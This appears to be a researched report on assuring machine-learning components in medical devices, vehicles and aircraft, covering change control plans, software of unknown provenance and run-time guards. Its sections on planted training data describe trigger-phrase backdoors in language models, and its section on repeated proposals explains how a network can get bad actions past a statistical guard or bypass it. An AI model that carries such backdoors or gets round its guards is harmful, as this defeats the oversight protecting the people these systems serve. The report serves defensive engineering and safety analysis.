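The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, within the ten-point margin.

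That margin is lenient. If version 2 had identified three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have roughly reversed, with a maximum loss of 9.1 points, and the update would still have passed the comparison. The 30% target would have been the stronger safeguard, because finding 31 of 83 patients gives a sensitivity of 37%, which is too close to 30% for a sample of that size to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

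#### What repeated use does to a test set

Testing both versions on the same patients ensures that differences in the results do not come from differences between patients. Good test data are also hard to replace. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the Fibresolve patients, and few doctors would operate on a patient just to test an update.

However, a developer who makes repeated attempts has more chances to pass by luck. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing and a developer tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming independent results. This is true even with new test patients each time. Reusing the same patients adds another problem, because developers learn from each result. If they see which patients the last version got wrong, they can choose changes that suit those patients, and the score will overstate how well the model works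 on others.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that no patient appears in both the training and test data, but keeping the two sets apart does not prevent this indirect learning. One reuse probably does little harm, but the risk grows if a maker tests a fifth or tenth update on the same 300 patients. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this learning but does not prescribe a method. Makers could tell developers only whether a model passed, limit the number of attempts, or replace some of the test patients each time.

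Test data also become outdated. The Fibresolve patients were enrolled in registries and clinical trials between 2005 and 2018. A new version can match the old one on those scans even if both have become less accurate on today's scanners. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will supplement or replace older data so that the results reflect current patients and care.

### How many devices have plans

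Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found few plans among recently authorised devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reported a higher figure for 2024 alone, as did Innolitics, which counted references to plans in the second quarter of 2026. A review of radiology devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, reported the lowest share, but it also includes older devices.

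| AI devices counted | Number | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Authorised in 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Authorised April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |
| Radiology only, all years to April 2026 | 870 | 34 | 3.9% |

These counts are hard to reconcile. The radiology review dates 22 of its 34 plans to 2025, leaving 12 for all other years, but the study of 2024 found 15 radiology devices with plans in that year alone. Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference, since the reviewers had to resolve discrepancies between the FDA's public database and the device's own summary for nine of the 34 devices.

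By every count, most makers do not use predetermined change control plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues see this as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect as yet unidentified barriers. One barrier may be the work of specifying and justifying changes that the maker might never make.

### What the public can see

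Most planned changes in radiology involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimising the algorithm. Dabek and colleagues checked whether four elements of each plan were publicly reported (a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users) and found all four for 72% of the plans. The radiology review scored disclosure from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. No public summary described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining.

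Critics also question the evidence behind the original devices. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues analyzed 1,357 AI devices and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness and 2.5% had registered prospective trials.

A 510(k) requires substantial equivalence to an existing device, not proof that patients live longer. The FDA may also have seen far more evidence than outsiders can, because the public summaries leave out trade secrets and other confidential information. These points fairly answer the charge that the FDA authorises devices without evidence, but they do not help a hospital decide whether to buy one. A pre-approved change plan can show that a new version is about as good as the old one, but not that it helps patients if nobody has measured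 whether the old one did.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA can learn about sudden failures from adverse event reports, but *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. A slightly less accurate model misses a few more diagnoses, and doctors might have missed some of them anyway.

Hospitals can detect such a decline if they eventually learn the correct diagnoses, but they need data from many patients. If Fibresolve's sensitivity fell from 41% to 31%, a monitoring programme would need about 140 patients with confirmed disease to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the disease were as common as it was in the study, the programme would have to follow about 500 patients to a final diagnosis, which could take a single hospital years.

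The FDA expects makers with pre-approved change plans to monitor their devices, and asks how they will track adverse events for each version and whether they can restore an earlier one. The right amount of monitoring is disputed. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, published by the Paragon Institute think tank, Coleman (2025) argues that regulators should concentrate on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and leave the rest to general safety processes. This would save effort on low-risk devices, but regulators would need to define "unpredictable" carefully. A locked classifier always gives the same output for the same input, yet its accuracy can fall when hospitals buy new scanners.

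### Europe's rule and the changes of 2026

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider defined it during the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, whereas the FDA has published dozens of pages on what a plan should contain.

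Medical AI in Europe must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own concept of a significant change. A retrained model could therefore qualify for the AI Act's exception and still need a new assessment under the device regulation. A proposed reform would add PCCPs to that regulation and remove much of this mismatch.

In the United States, a new quality-system rule took effect on 2 February 2026, replacing most of the FDA's own requirements with the international standard ISO 13485. The rule matters for PCCPs because makers keep test results in their quality systems, and the FDA does not review those results before an update. The FDA refused a petition to exempt software that detects abnormalities in medical images from 510(k) review, which the radiology review interprets as confirming that the agency prefers to manage later changes through PCCPs. In August, the International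 Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for regulators adopting PCCPs, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The same month, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Plans in both the US and the EU can cover only changes that the maker foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, the maker of a monitor retrained it for another purpose and only then discovered that it could predict instability.

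## Treating the model as software of unknown provenance

A company with a change control plan trains its own model, so it knows which data and tools it used. Many other companies download a network that someone else trained, or send their inputs to one on a vendor's servers, and can't reconstruct how it came to behave as it does. Engineers faced an earlier version of this problem when they began to build critical systems on operating systems and code libraries that other people had written for other purposes.

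IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). According to the US edition, AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), it covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and software that lacks adequate development records. A downloaded neural network often fits both descriptions. However, a company cannot class its whole product as SOUP, so even if it adds little more than a user interface to a bought language model, it must still meet the standard for the product.

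### What companies must do with SOUP

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) describes the duties IEC 62304 places on a company that uses software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The company must plan how to integrate and test each SOUP item, and specify its functions, its performance and the hardware it needs. It must keep a register of these items, check whether any fault a supplier publishes affects safety, and analyse the risks again when an item changes. It does not have to find out how the supplier developed the item. These duties come from the 2006 standard and its 2015 amendment. The website MedDeviceGuide expected a second edition, with explicit provisions for AI, by August 2026.

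The UK Health and Safety Executive published a study in 2001 on when such software deserves trust. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, summarise their findings. Widely used software can become very reliable, because users report faults and developers fix them. If a program has N faults at release, and each causes d failures before someone fixes it, then after a total of t years of use the mean time to failure is at least

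e·t / (N·d)

where e is about 2.718. With ten faults, each fixed after its first failure, 1,000 years of combined use guarantees a mean time to failure of at least 272 years. If an upgrade then adds five new faults, the guaranteed figure ten years of use later is below 5.5 years, however well the old code has performed. A small, stable program with good fault reporting therefore earns trust, while one that keeps gaining features may never become more reliable.

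Bishop and colleagues also advise engineers to work out how each SOUP item could fail dangerously and to build defences against those failures. Their example, DUST-EXPERT, is a program for advising factories on how to prevent dust explosions. Its developers accepted Microsoft Windows as the platform partly because users would notice its failures as crashes or freezes. They could not rely on users to notice faulty code from the C++ compiler, so they checked for it with static analysis and statistical tests. A neural network's errors are more like the compiler's, since a wrong answer usually looks like a right one.

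### Proven in use

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous operation, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 2 requires fewer than one per million hours. To reuse existing software, engineers must show that its developers followed the standard, show that it is proven in use, or assess the finished software to make up for gaps in its development record.

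Few neural network developers have followed the standard, and a later assessment would find requirements and traceability missing. A proven-in-use argument looks more promising because it relies on a record of past operation.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits the route to SIL 1 and 2. Engineers must document every combination of inputs, sequence of calls and timing that the new use will involve, and show that these combinations occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use, on the same hardware.

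Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, uses an invented temperature sensor to show why the frequency of operating conditions matters. A hundred sensors have run the same software for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. A new customer's plant reaches extreme temperatures every day, whereas earlier plants reached them rarely and then shut down. The sensor's specification covers those temperatures, but the new version of the sensor contains replacement chips that raise more error signals in the heat. When four signals arrive together for the third time, the software runs out of space to log them and stops. In the earlier plants, each shutdown had reset the log. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

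The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 required only "sufficiently similar" use, which an assessor could have accepted here. IEC intends to replace that wording with the stricter 2016 conditions in a future revision.

Ladkin adds that engineers must detect every failure and have enough hours of use. Showing SIL 1 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, and SIL 2 takes about three million. Ladkin gives the same hours but labels them 90%, which understates the confidence. As in testing, any repair restarts the count of failure-free hours.

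### Applying the rules to a network

A company can include someone else's model in a product as a library, as data that the program loads when it runs, or as an online service. Stirbu and colleagues argue that the model is SOUP in all three cases. How many of the duties a company can fulfil depends on whether it holds the weights:

| Duty | Network the company holds as a file | Model on a vendor's servers |
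|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Yes, with a checksum | Only by the vendor's label |
| State what it must do, and how well | Yes for a narrow task, usually as an error rate | Yes for a narrow task |
| State the hardware it needs | Yes | The vendor chooses the hardware |
| Test it in the product | Yes | Yes, but the result may stop applying without notice |
| Review its published faults | Hardly any lists exist | Hardly any lists exist |
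| Analyse the risk of each change | Yes, because the company decides when to update | Only if the company learns of the change |
| Show that it is proven in use | Rarely | Almost never |

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) points out that the library that runs a network is also software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Medical regulators also expect validation of the tools used to label the data and train the network, and a company that only bought the trained network can't provide it.

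#### Known faults

The supplier of an operating system can list a fault along with the conditions that trigger it, so device makers can avoid those conditions. Model vendors mostly publish averages. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that seven of nine vendors published numerical safety results, but device makers can't tell from an average which inputs to avoid.

A complete list of a model's anomalies would be impractical. IEC 62304 defines an anomaly as any departure from what people expect, whether based on a specification or only on someone's experience. By that definition, a network that misreads 1% of a million images produces 10,000 anomalies, and retraining would make the list out of date. Stirbu and colleagues instead want the supplier to document the model's input data, its design and how to interpret its outputs, and if possible to provide validation data, so that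 the buyer can check the integration.

#### A record of use

Nobody can document every image that a neural network will receive from a camera, and IEC acknowledges that proof from use can be difficult when the inputs are analogue. Engineers can compare the conditions listed in an operational design domain, such as the share of rainy nights, but the same conditions can produce different images.

Undetected failures weaken the record further. If users notice only one wrong answer in ten, 300,000 hours without a reported failure support a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours instead of one in 100,000.

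The formula from the 2001 study also gives only a weak guarantee for language models. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) believe that these models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. If a model had a million such defects, the formula would guarantee a mean time to failure of only about a day after 1,000 years of combined use. The actual mean time could be much longer, but the record of use alone couldn't show that. The formula also assumes that developers can fix one fault without disturbing the rest, which retraining can't guarantee.

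#### Models that change without notice

When engineers use an ordinary library, they choose when to adopt a new version and test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that hosted language models break this practice, because vendors can change the weights, safety policies or serving software behind an unchanged address. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version added around its code. The code itself may have been no worse, but an application that ran the output directly would have stopped working.

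Abraham and Bucknall checked what the nine vendors disclose. All offered dated or versioned labels, and five documented a label that customers could use to stay on one version. Only two published a central list of the version each general label currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered the label "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in service was the one in the published safety evaluation. The study used only public information, so it would miss any better assurances that large customers obtain by contract.

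Customers can look for changes themselves. Some services report the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model assigns to the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and compared these numbers over time, averaging several replies to smooth out rounding differences. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. They monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The other 160 showed none, but a safety argument has to cover the service the company actually uses.

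A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the necessary numbers. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, though either is a reason to repeat the tests. If the tests then fail, the company can return to an earlier hosted model only if the vendor still offers it, whereas airlines could return their A320s to an earlier software version.

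### Planted training data

A reviewer can look for malicious instructions in a library's source code, but can't find a planted behaviour by reading a network's weights. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker may be able to add training examples without access to the developer's computers.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred planted documents could train a language model to produce gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number of documents needed hardly grew as the models and their training sets became larger, so adding clean data did little to dilute the attack. Because the behaviour was harmless and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, the experiment did not settle whether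 so few documents could plant a dangerous hidden behaviour in a frontier model.

Inspecting samples of the data offers little protection. If 250 documents in a billion are planted, a random sample of a million has only about a 22% chance of containing one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. A record of past use doesn't help much either. Ordinary users may never type the trigger phrase, so a model could pass every test and run for years before the attacker used it.

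Tampering can also happen after training. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

### How much credit to give the model

Assurance credit is the extent to which a safety argument relies on a component's own quality. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum in how much credit a learned component should get. At the dependability end, engineers give it none and rely on the rest of the system to contain its errors. At the trustworthiness end, they give it full credit based on its training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the dependability approach closely resembles earlier methods for using software of unknown provenance (SOUP) in critical systems.

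Suppose a system may fail dangerously on at most one demand in a million. If engineers give the model no credit, they assume it could be wrong every time, so the other parts must catch all but one in a million of its errors. If they can show the model is wrong on at most one demand in 1,000, the other parts may miss one error in 1,000. Around 3,000 random tests without a failure could support that error rate for the model, but only for the version tested.

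The best argument for giving the model no credit is that engineers then don't need to know what is inside it. A safety argument that never relied on the model still holds if a silent update or a planted document makes the model worse. Bloomfield and Rushby advise treating learned components as untrusted black boxes. They accept that further training suppresses many harmful outputs, but expect it to miss some because the defects are numerous and individually rare.

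The argument for giving the model credit starts from tasks for which nothing outside the model can detect a wrong answer. Checking whether a camera network has missed a pedestrian requires another component that can detect the pedestrian, usually another learned network. Simple automatic braking covers some cases, but frontal collisions are only some of the 37 accident categories in the US crash data that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. For research or correspondence, it is hard even to define a correct answer. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that when AI supplies a system's main function, the checker will probably use AI too. Engineers then have to trust some learned component and need evidence of its quality.

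This is a convincing objection to giving no credit in such cases, but it doesn't justify full credit. The amount should depend on the evidence. A frozen sign detector with thousands of independent labelled tests can get some credit, while a hosted model can get very little if its customers can't confirm which version they are using. Credit doesn't transfer automatically between products. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A vendor could compile test results and field experience for its model once, as the 2001 study recommended for SOUP, but each company using the model would still have to show that the evidence fits its own use.

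## Isolating the network behind an assured guard and fallback

A safety argument that takes no credit for a network must rest on the parts around it. These are usually a guard, which checks the network's output at run time and can block it, and a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the guard intervenes. Engineers write both as conventional software and assure them by conventional methods. The argument holds only if a fault in the network cannot corrupt the guard, delay it or bypass it to reach the controls.

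### Partitioning memory, time and controls

When the guard and the network run on one computer, partitioning keeps them apart.

To partition memory, the processor gives each program its own range of addresses and blocks writes outside it. If a bug makes the inference code write past the end of an array, the guard's data stay intact.

The operating system partitions time with a fixed schedule, which might give the network 70 of every 100 milliseconds and the guard 10. If the network's calculation runs too long, it loses the processor at the end of its slot and the guard still starts on time. A schedule is not enough on a chip with several cores, because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and can slow each other down, as Aït-Aïssa and colleagues measured. Engineers have to allow for the worst such delay when they set the length of the guard's slot.

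The network must also have no direct connection to the brakes or control surfaces. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which covers unmanned aircraft, places a switch in front of them. Only the guard controls the switch, which passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

Partitioning deals with a network that crashes, hangs or overwrites memory, but it does not stop a wrong command that arrives on time through the proper channel, which is how an error in the learned function appears.

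### The Simplex pattern

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described a remedy in 1998, the Simplex architecture, as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it was running. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that engineers have. Engineers now call the general method run-time assurance. In ASTM's version, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data. It discards impossible values and compares readings with each other and with the physics of the vehicle.
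2. The unassured function, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
3. A safety monitor compares the command, the vehicle's behaviour or both with a trigger threshold.
4. If they are within the threshold, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch selects the fallback.
5. The monitor may return control to the network once its output is acceptable again.

The design has two boundaries. The outer one is the predefined bounds, and crossing it counts as a failure. The inner one is the trigger threshold, and the gap between the two gives the fallback the room it needs to work.

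The protection has its own operational domain, which ASTM calls coverage. It consists of the conditions in which engineers have shown that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can handle it. If a drone's monitor works only above 50 metres and its fallback only in winds below 12 m/s, the protection covers neither a calm flight at 30 metres nor a high flight in a gale. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system is used only within its coverage.

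This arrangement shifts the rigour from the network to the parts around it. ASTM derives the assurance level of the monitor, switch and fallback from the hazard that a failure of the network would cause, so these parts need the strictest level if that failure could be catastrophic. Developers can then use a network without conventional development records and replace it after certification with few changes to the approval. ASTM adds that designers should not use the arrangement to excuse a poorly designed network.

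### When the guard must act

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake at 2 m/s² after a half-second delay. The stopping-distance formula used for the parking car, vt + v²/2a, gives 5 + 25 = 30 metres. If the guard triggers the fallback only when the obstacle is 25 metres away, the vehicle hits it at about 4.5 m/s.

Triggering at exactly 30 metres is also too late, because the guard checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s², by the next check the vehicle may have moved another metre and reached 10.3 m/s, from which it needs 31.7 metres to stop. The guard must therefore hand over to the fallback at any check where the distance is below about 32.7 metres.

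In general, S is the set of all states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The guard lets the network act only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in S. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the system is still in S, so it can keep the system safe. A system that starts in S therefore stays safe whatever the network does, provided that the guard, the fallback and the model of the vehicle are correct.

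S is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, 25 metres from the obstacle, has broken no limit but is already outside S.

Engineers usually cannot write S as a formula for an aircraft, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, compute it in flight. At each moment, their software simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state for a fixed time ahead. The state is in S if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a condition that the fallback can maintain. Their fallback for a jet is a level 180-degree turn, whose radius at speed v and bank angle φ is v²/(g·tan φ), where g is gravitational acceleration. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 km, so the guard must begin the turn at least that far from a boundary straight ahead.

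The calculation is correct only if its physical assumptions are. If the road is slippery and the vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, and the guard triggers at 30 metres, the vehicle will still be moving at 5 m/s, half its original speed, when it reaches the obstacle.

A better fallback also gives the network more freedom. Braking at 4 m/s² reduces the 30 metres to 17.5. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied this to mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, switching between several fallback controllers according to circumstances. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller steered it.

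### What the guard has to perceive

A geofence is a boundary around the airspace in which a drone may fly. A guard can enforce it using a conventional navigation system, which supplies the drone's position and speed, and a conventional guidance system, which turns or stops the drone. At 20 m/s, with half a second's delay and braking at 5 m/s², the drone needs 50 metres to stop. If its position may be wrong by 5 metres, the guard must act 55 metres from the fence, plus a margin for the interval between checks. Nothing in this calculation depends on machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby regard the drone as fully assurable, however bad the network that flies it. They add that designers can sometimes choose a concept that can be guarded without machine learning. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

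A road vehicle's guard can use the same braking formula, but it also needs the distance to the nearest pedestrian. In most street scenes, only systems that use learned perception can supply that distance. The guard can therefore do its arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong answer because the pedestrian is missing from its input data.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. According to the accident investigation that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar then classified her in turn as "other", a vehicle, a mixture of the two, a bicycle, unknown, and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was heading.

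A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second needs about 43 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in a little over two seconds at its initial speed, so the system detected her early enough for a guard to act. But the guard would have needed a prediction that she would enter the car's path, which the perception system failed to provide. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now combine sensors in better ways, but that nobody knows how to assure the result.

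Simple emergency braking with conventional sensors avoids this dependence but gives incomplete protection. The American Automobile Association found existing systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. These systems met a voluntary standard that is weaker than the rule the United States will apply to new cars by September 2029.

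### Which designs can be assured

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs for a vehicle whose perception and driving decisions both use machine learning. Perception builds a model of the surroundings, which lists the objects nearby and their positions, and the driving software acts on that model. The most instructive designs differ in what the guard relies on:

| Design | What the guard relies on | Can engineers assure the vehicle? |
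|---|---|---|
| No guard | Nothing | No |
| Action guard, which checks each planned action | The learned model of the surroundings | No |
| Action guard, with two different perception systems building one model | A learned model, somewhat better supported | Weakly |
| Backup guard, such as emergency braking | Its own conventional sensing | Yes, for the hazards it covers |
| Action guard and backup guard together | Both | Yes, because of the backup |

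The action guard fails because it shares the network's errors. Engineers can prove that its software never permits an action that would hit an object in perception's model of the scene, but if perception has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving into the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety layers for self-driving cars. A second, different perception system helps only to the extent that the two systems miss different things, which is hard to demonstrate.

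An action guard is still worth having in front of a backup. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when the plant drifts towards its limits, and a fully assured shutdown system acts if both fail. Engineers don't rely on the limitation system in the final safety argument, but it makes expensive and disruptive shutdowns less frequent.

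A car's driving software might correctly identify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. An action guard that also treats the box as an unknown object could change lanes earlier, so the backup doesn't have to act. If the backup would otherwise brake hard 100 times a year and the action guard prevents 95 of those, passengers experience five. The claim that the car won't hit anything still depends on the backup alone.

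### Flights under a guard

The best-known guard in service, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, contains no machine learning and supervises a human pilot as the unassured component. It predicts the flight path over the terrain and, when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses such a system as a worked example because a pilot may be unconscious or disoriented. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the F-16's system acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have acted, so it seldom interferes with a mission.

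The Air Force has also put neural networks behind a guard in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at its Test Pilot School. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a safety pilot. The school left the trips unchanged when it installed machine learning and first let AI fly the aircraft in late 2022. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every AI flight test since had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

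In September 2023 the AI flew a dogfight against a human pilot. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect it during the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that in 2026 AI agents on the same aircraft flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, using live infrared data. These results support a design with a trained pilot in the cockpit as the final safeguard, so they do not apply directly to an aircraft with nobody on board.

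Singletary and colleagues tested a software-only guard on the X-62A in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, it blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback

λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of S. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard completed all 14 test points in five flights. If these were a random sample from an unlimited set of such tests, 14 successes would support only a failure probability below about 19% at 95% confidence, so assurance has to rest mainly on the formal argument.

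The tests also showed where that argument was approximate. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the guard's model simplifies how the real control system responds. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, and the guard began to act well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor. A stronger fallback would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

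Cofer describes a trial on a test aircraft in which a neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft, with a conventional planner as the fallback. The guard, built by Collins, predicted both aircraft's paths and selected a plan. The scenarios included moving bad weather and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective. The guard needed no camera because it got the other aircraft's position from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their location. It would not have protected against an aircraft that was not broadcasting.

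*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural network controllers. However, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

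### Repeated proposals

The Simplex argument assumes that the network proposes one action at a time and that the guard's check is exact. Many newer planners generate several candidate actions or retry when the guard rejects one, and many guards use a statistical check that is sometimes wrong.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated attempts can get a bad action past the guard. An action is bad if the fallback could no longer keep the system safe after it. Suppose a guard wrongly admits a bad action 5% of the time, and the network submits up to ten bad actions, stopping when one gets through. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that it admits one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, the same as for the developer who tests ten unacceptable medical models. With 50 tries it is 92%. This can happen even if the network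 has no intention of defeating the guard. If the guard makes the same mistake on every candidate, ten tries are no worse than one, but in the worst case the chance is 50%.

To repair the guarantee, Wan and colleagues have the guard work out the whole set of allowed actions without relying on the proposals. The guard's error rate must then be the probability that this set contains any bad action. If that probability is 5%, the chance of executing a bad action is at most 5%, however many proposals the network makes and however it chooses among them. Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on the guard gives the same bound for every possible network.

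Suppose the vehicle's sensors put the obstacle 30 metres away, with an error of at most 2 metres. The guard assumes 28 metres and solves 0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 28, which allows every speed up to 9.6 m/s. If the network proposes 12 m/s, the guard blocks it every time. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the obstacle is at least 28 metres away. Wan and colleagues recommend using a fixed calculation for the allowed set and confining all the statistical risk to the estimate of the system's state, because otherwise the risks of successive decisions add up. A guard that makes 36,000 decisions an hour with a one-in-a-million risk each time can guarantee only that the hourly risk is at most 3.6%.

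The guarantee also requires that the network cannot bypass the guard. If the network can reach the controls directly 1% of the time, the guard gives no protection during that 1%. Skipping the check when the network outputs high confidence also creates a bypass, since a faulty network can output high confidence every time.

When these conditions hold, developers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument. An airline that updates a component every month would no longer need tens of thousands of test hours to show that each version is safe, but it would still have to test whether each version does its job well.

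However, the fallback has to be good enough for this. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 uses. If the old network triggers it once in 1,000 hours, the fallback fails once in ten million hours. If a worse network triggers it every hour, the fallback fails once in 10,000 hours. Wan and colleagues cover this case by requiring the bound on the fallback's risk to hold for every possible network. A fallback assured only for rare use does not meet that requirement, so the quality of the network still matters to safety.

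### False alarms and crude interventions

A guard that acts early enough to be safe sometimes acts when there is no danger. Better engineering can reduce this, but Wan and colleagues show that there is a limit when two situations look alike to the sensors. Suppose an object ahead is either a plastic bag, which the car can safely drive over, or a small animal-sized robot that would damage the car. Let α be the chance that the guard wrongly lets the car drive on towards the robot, and β the chance that it needlessly stops the car for the bag. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

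α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.3 and the guard may fail to stop for the robot at most 1% of the time, it must stop for the bag at least 69% of the time. No check on the same readings can do better. Designers can get better sensors, choose an action that is safe in both cases (such as slowing down early), or keep the vehicle out of places where the two are hard to tell apart.

Frequent switching between the network and the fallback is itself a problem. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate, avoid jolts when control switches, and prevent chattering, in which control flips rapidly back and forth. A common fix is to return control to the network only when the vehicle is well inside the threshold, which leaves the fallback in control for longer.

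Emergency braking is also a crude response to most road hazards, and it can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the driving software must allow for the guard's behaviour. It may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre because the guard would brake halfway through. Designers therefore have to develop the guard and the driving software together, although the safety argument treats them as separate.

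### Hazards the guard was never told about

A guard enforces only the limits that someone specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that guards for self-driving cars mostly check for collisions, departures from the drivable surface and infeasible manoeuvres, and do not usually check whether a command will take the car into a restricted area. A car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane, as Waymo's did, can satisfy every collision limit. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, often endangering people the cars never came close to hitting.

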